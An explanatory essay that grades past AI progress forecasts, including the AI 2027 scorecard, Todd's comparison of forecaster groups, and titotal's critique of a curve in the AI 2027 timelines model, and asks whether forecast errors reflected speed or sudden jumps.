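In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

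These averages combine very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The averages also depend on the weighting. Giving each prediction equal weight, instead of each category, would have raised February's 65% to a mean of 75%.

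In February, AI's speedup of software research was behind the scenario's schedule, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start. By November, they judged from METR's report that it was five months ahead. A single pace of progress is therefore a poor guide to when AI will replace a research team, because the speedup can change much faster than benchmarks or revenue.

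Most other forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with various groups' forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

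| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

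Not everything in Todd's comparison moved faster than expected. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He attributes many of his errors to expecting a rate of progress halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but the faster trend continued.

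The older compute-based forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Davidson made a similar mistake. Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that both predicted AI spending and the price of computation fairly well. But he said they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

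### A curve that reached infinity

In mid-2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the code behind the dates in *AI 2027*. One of the forecast's two models included a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore predicts a superhuman coder within that time, no matter what time horizon AI starts with or a superhuman coder needs.

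With the model's central numbers, starting from 15 *nanoseconds* instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings but delays the predicted arrival by only eight months. At a constant 4.5 months each, the extra doublings would take more than 13 years. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also objected that the model had treated the 10% as certain, despite its large effect on the dates. And he found one of the arguments for accelerating growth to be backward. The forecasters had noted that the delay between training a model and releasing it was shrinking. But if older models had waited longer for release, the real gaps between models were wider than the release dates suggest, so progress had been slower than it looked.

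Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He disagreed with titotal about method and philosophy but accepted some criticisms. He agreed to remove the argument about release delays and added uncertainty about the 10% to a revised model. The scorecard later acknowledged an error in a graph published with the scenario. Actual time horizons have grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. By August 2026, the forecasters cited disagreement about accelerating time horizons as a reason to look for other methods.

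titotal was right that the curve's shape, which had little evidence behind it, drove the result. That doesn't mean the dates were too early. The project's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later, in large part because it assumed that AI would help less with research before then. METR's report suggests that this correction went too far.

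### Were these errors about speed or about jumps?

Most of the errors concern the speed of progress. Cotra and Davidson used too low a rate of algorithmic progress, and Todd gave too much weight to an old trend. The *AI 2027* scorecard can't detect jumps, because it compares only total progress with the prediction. If a scenario predicts a gain of 20 points in a year and the real gain is 13, the scorecard gives 65% of the predicted pace whether the 13 points came gradually or overnight.

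A better test comes from Greenblatt, who in early 2025 saw fairly good arguments that much larger training runs would soon produce very fast progress, especially in programming. That August, Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this had not happened. Time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but there had been no very large jumps. This is modest evidence against sudden increases in training scale as a cause of jumps.

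Mathematics is harder to classify. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. A jump in AI ability could explain the 28-year error, but so could steady progress if researchers had misjudged how much ability such problems require. Todd, who had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, says he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing truly new insights. If a misjudgment like this explains the error, forecasters could also be overestimating or underestimating the ability an SAR requires.

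The speedup that surprised the AI Futures Project in November is mainly a change in slope. It is evidence that their model has the strength or timing of the feedback wrong, but with different constants the model could have produced the same speedup gradually. If part of METR's result reflects a one-time gain from Mythos, the forecast error also includes a jump, equal to only about five months of progress.

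None of these records is much evidence for or against a rare, large jump near the level of an SAR. Even if such a jump had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in the 18 months that Todd examined.
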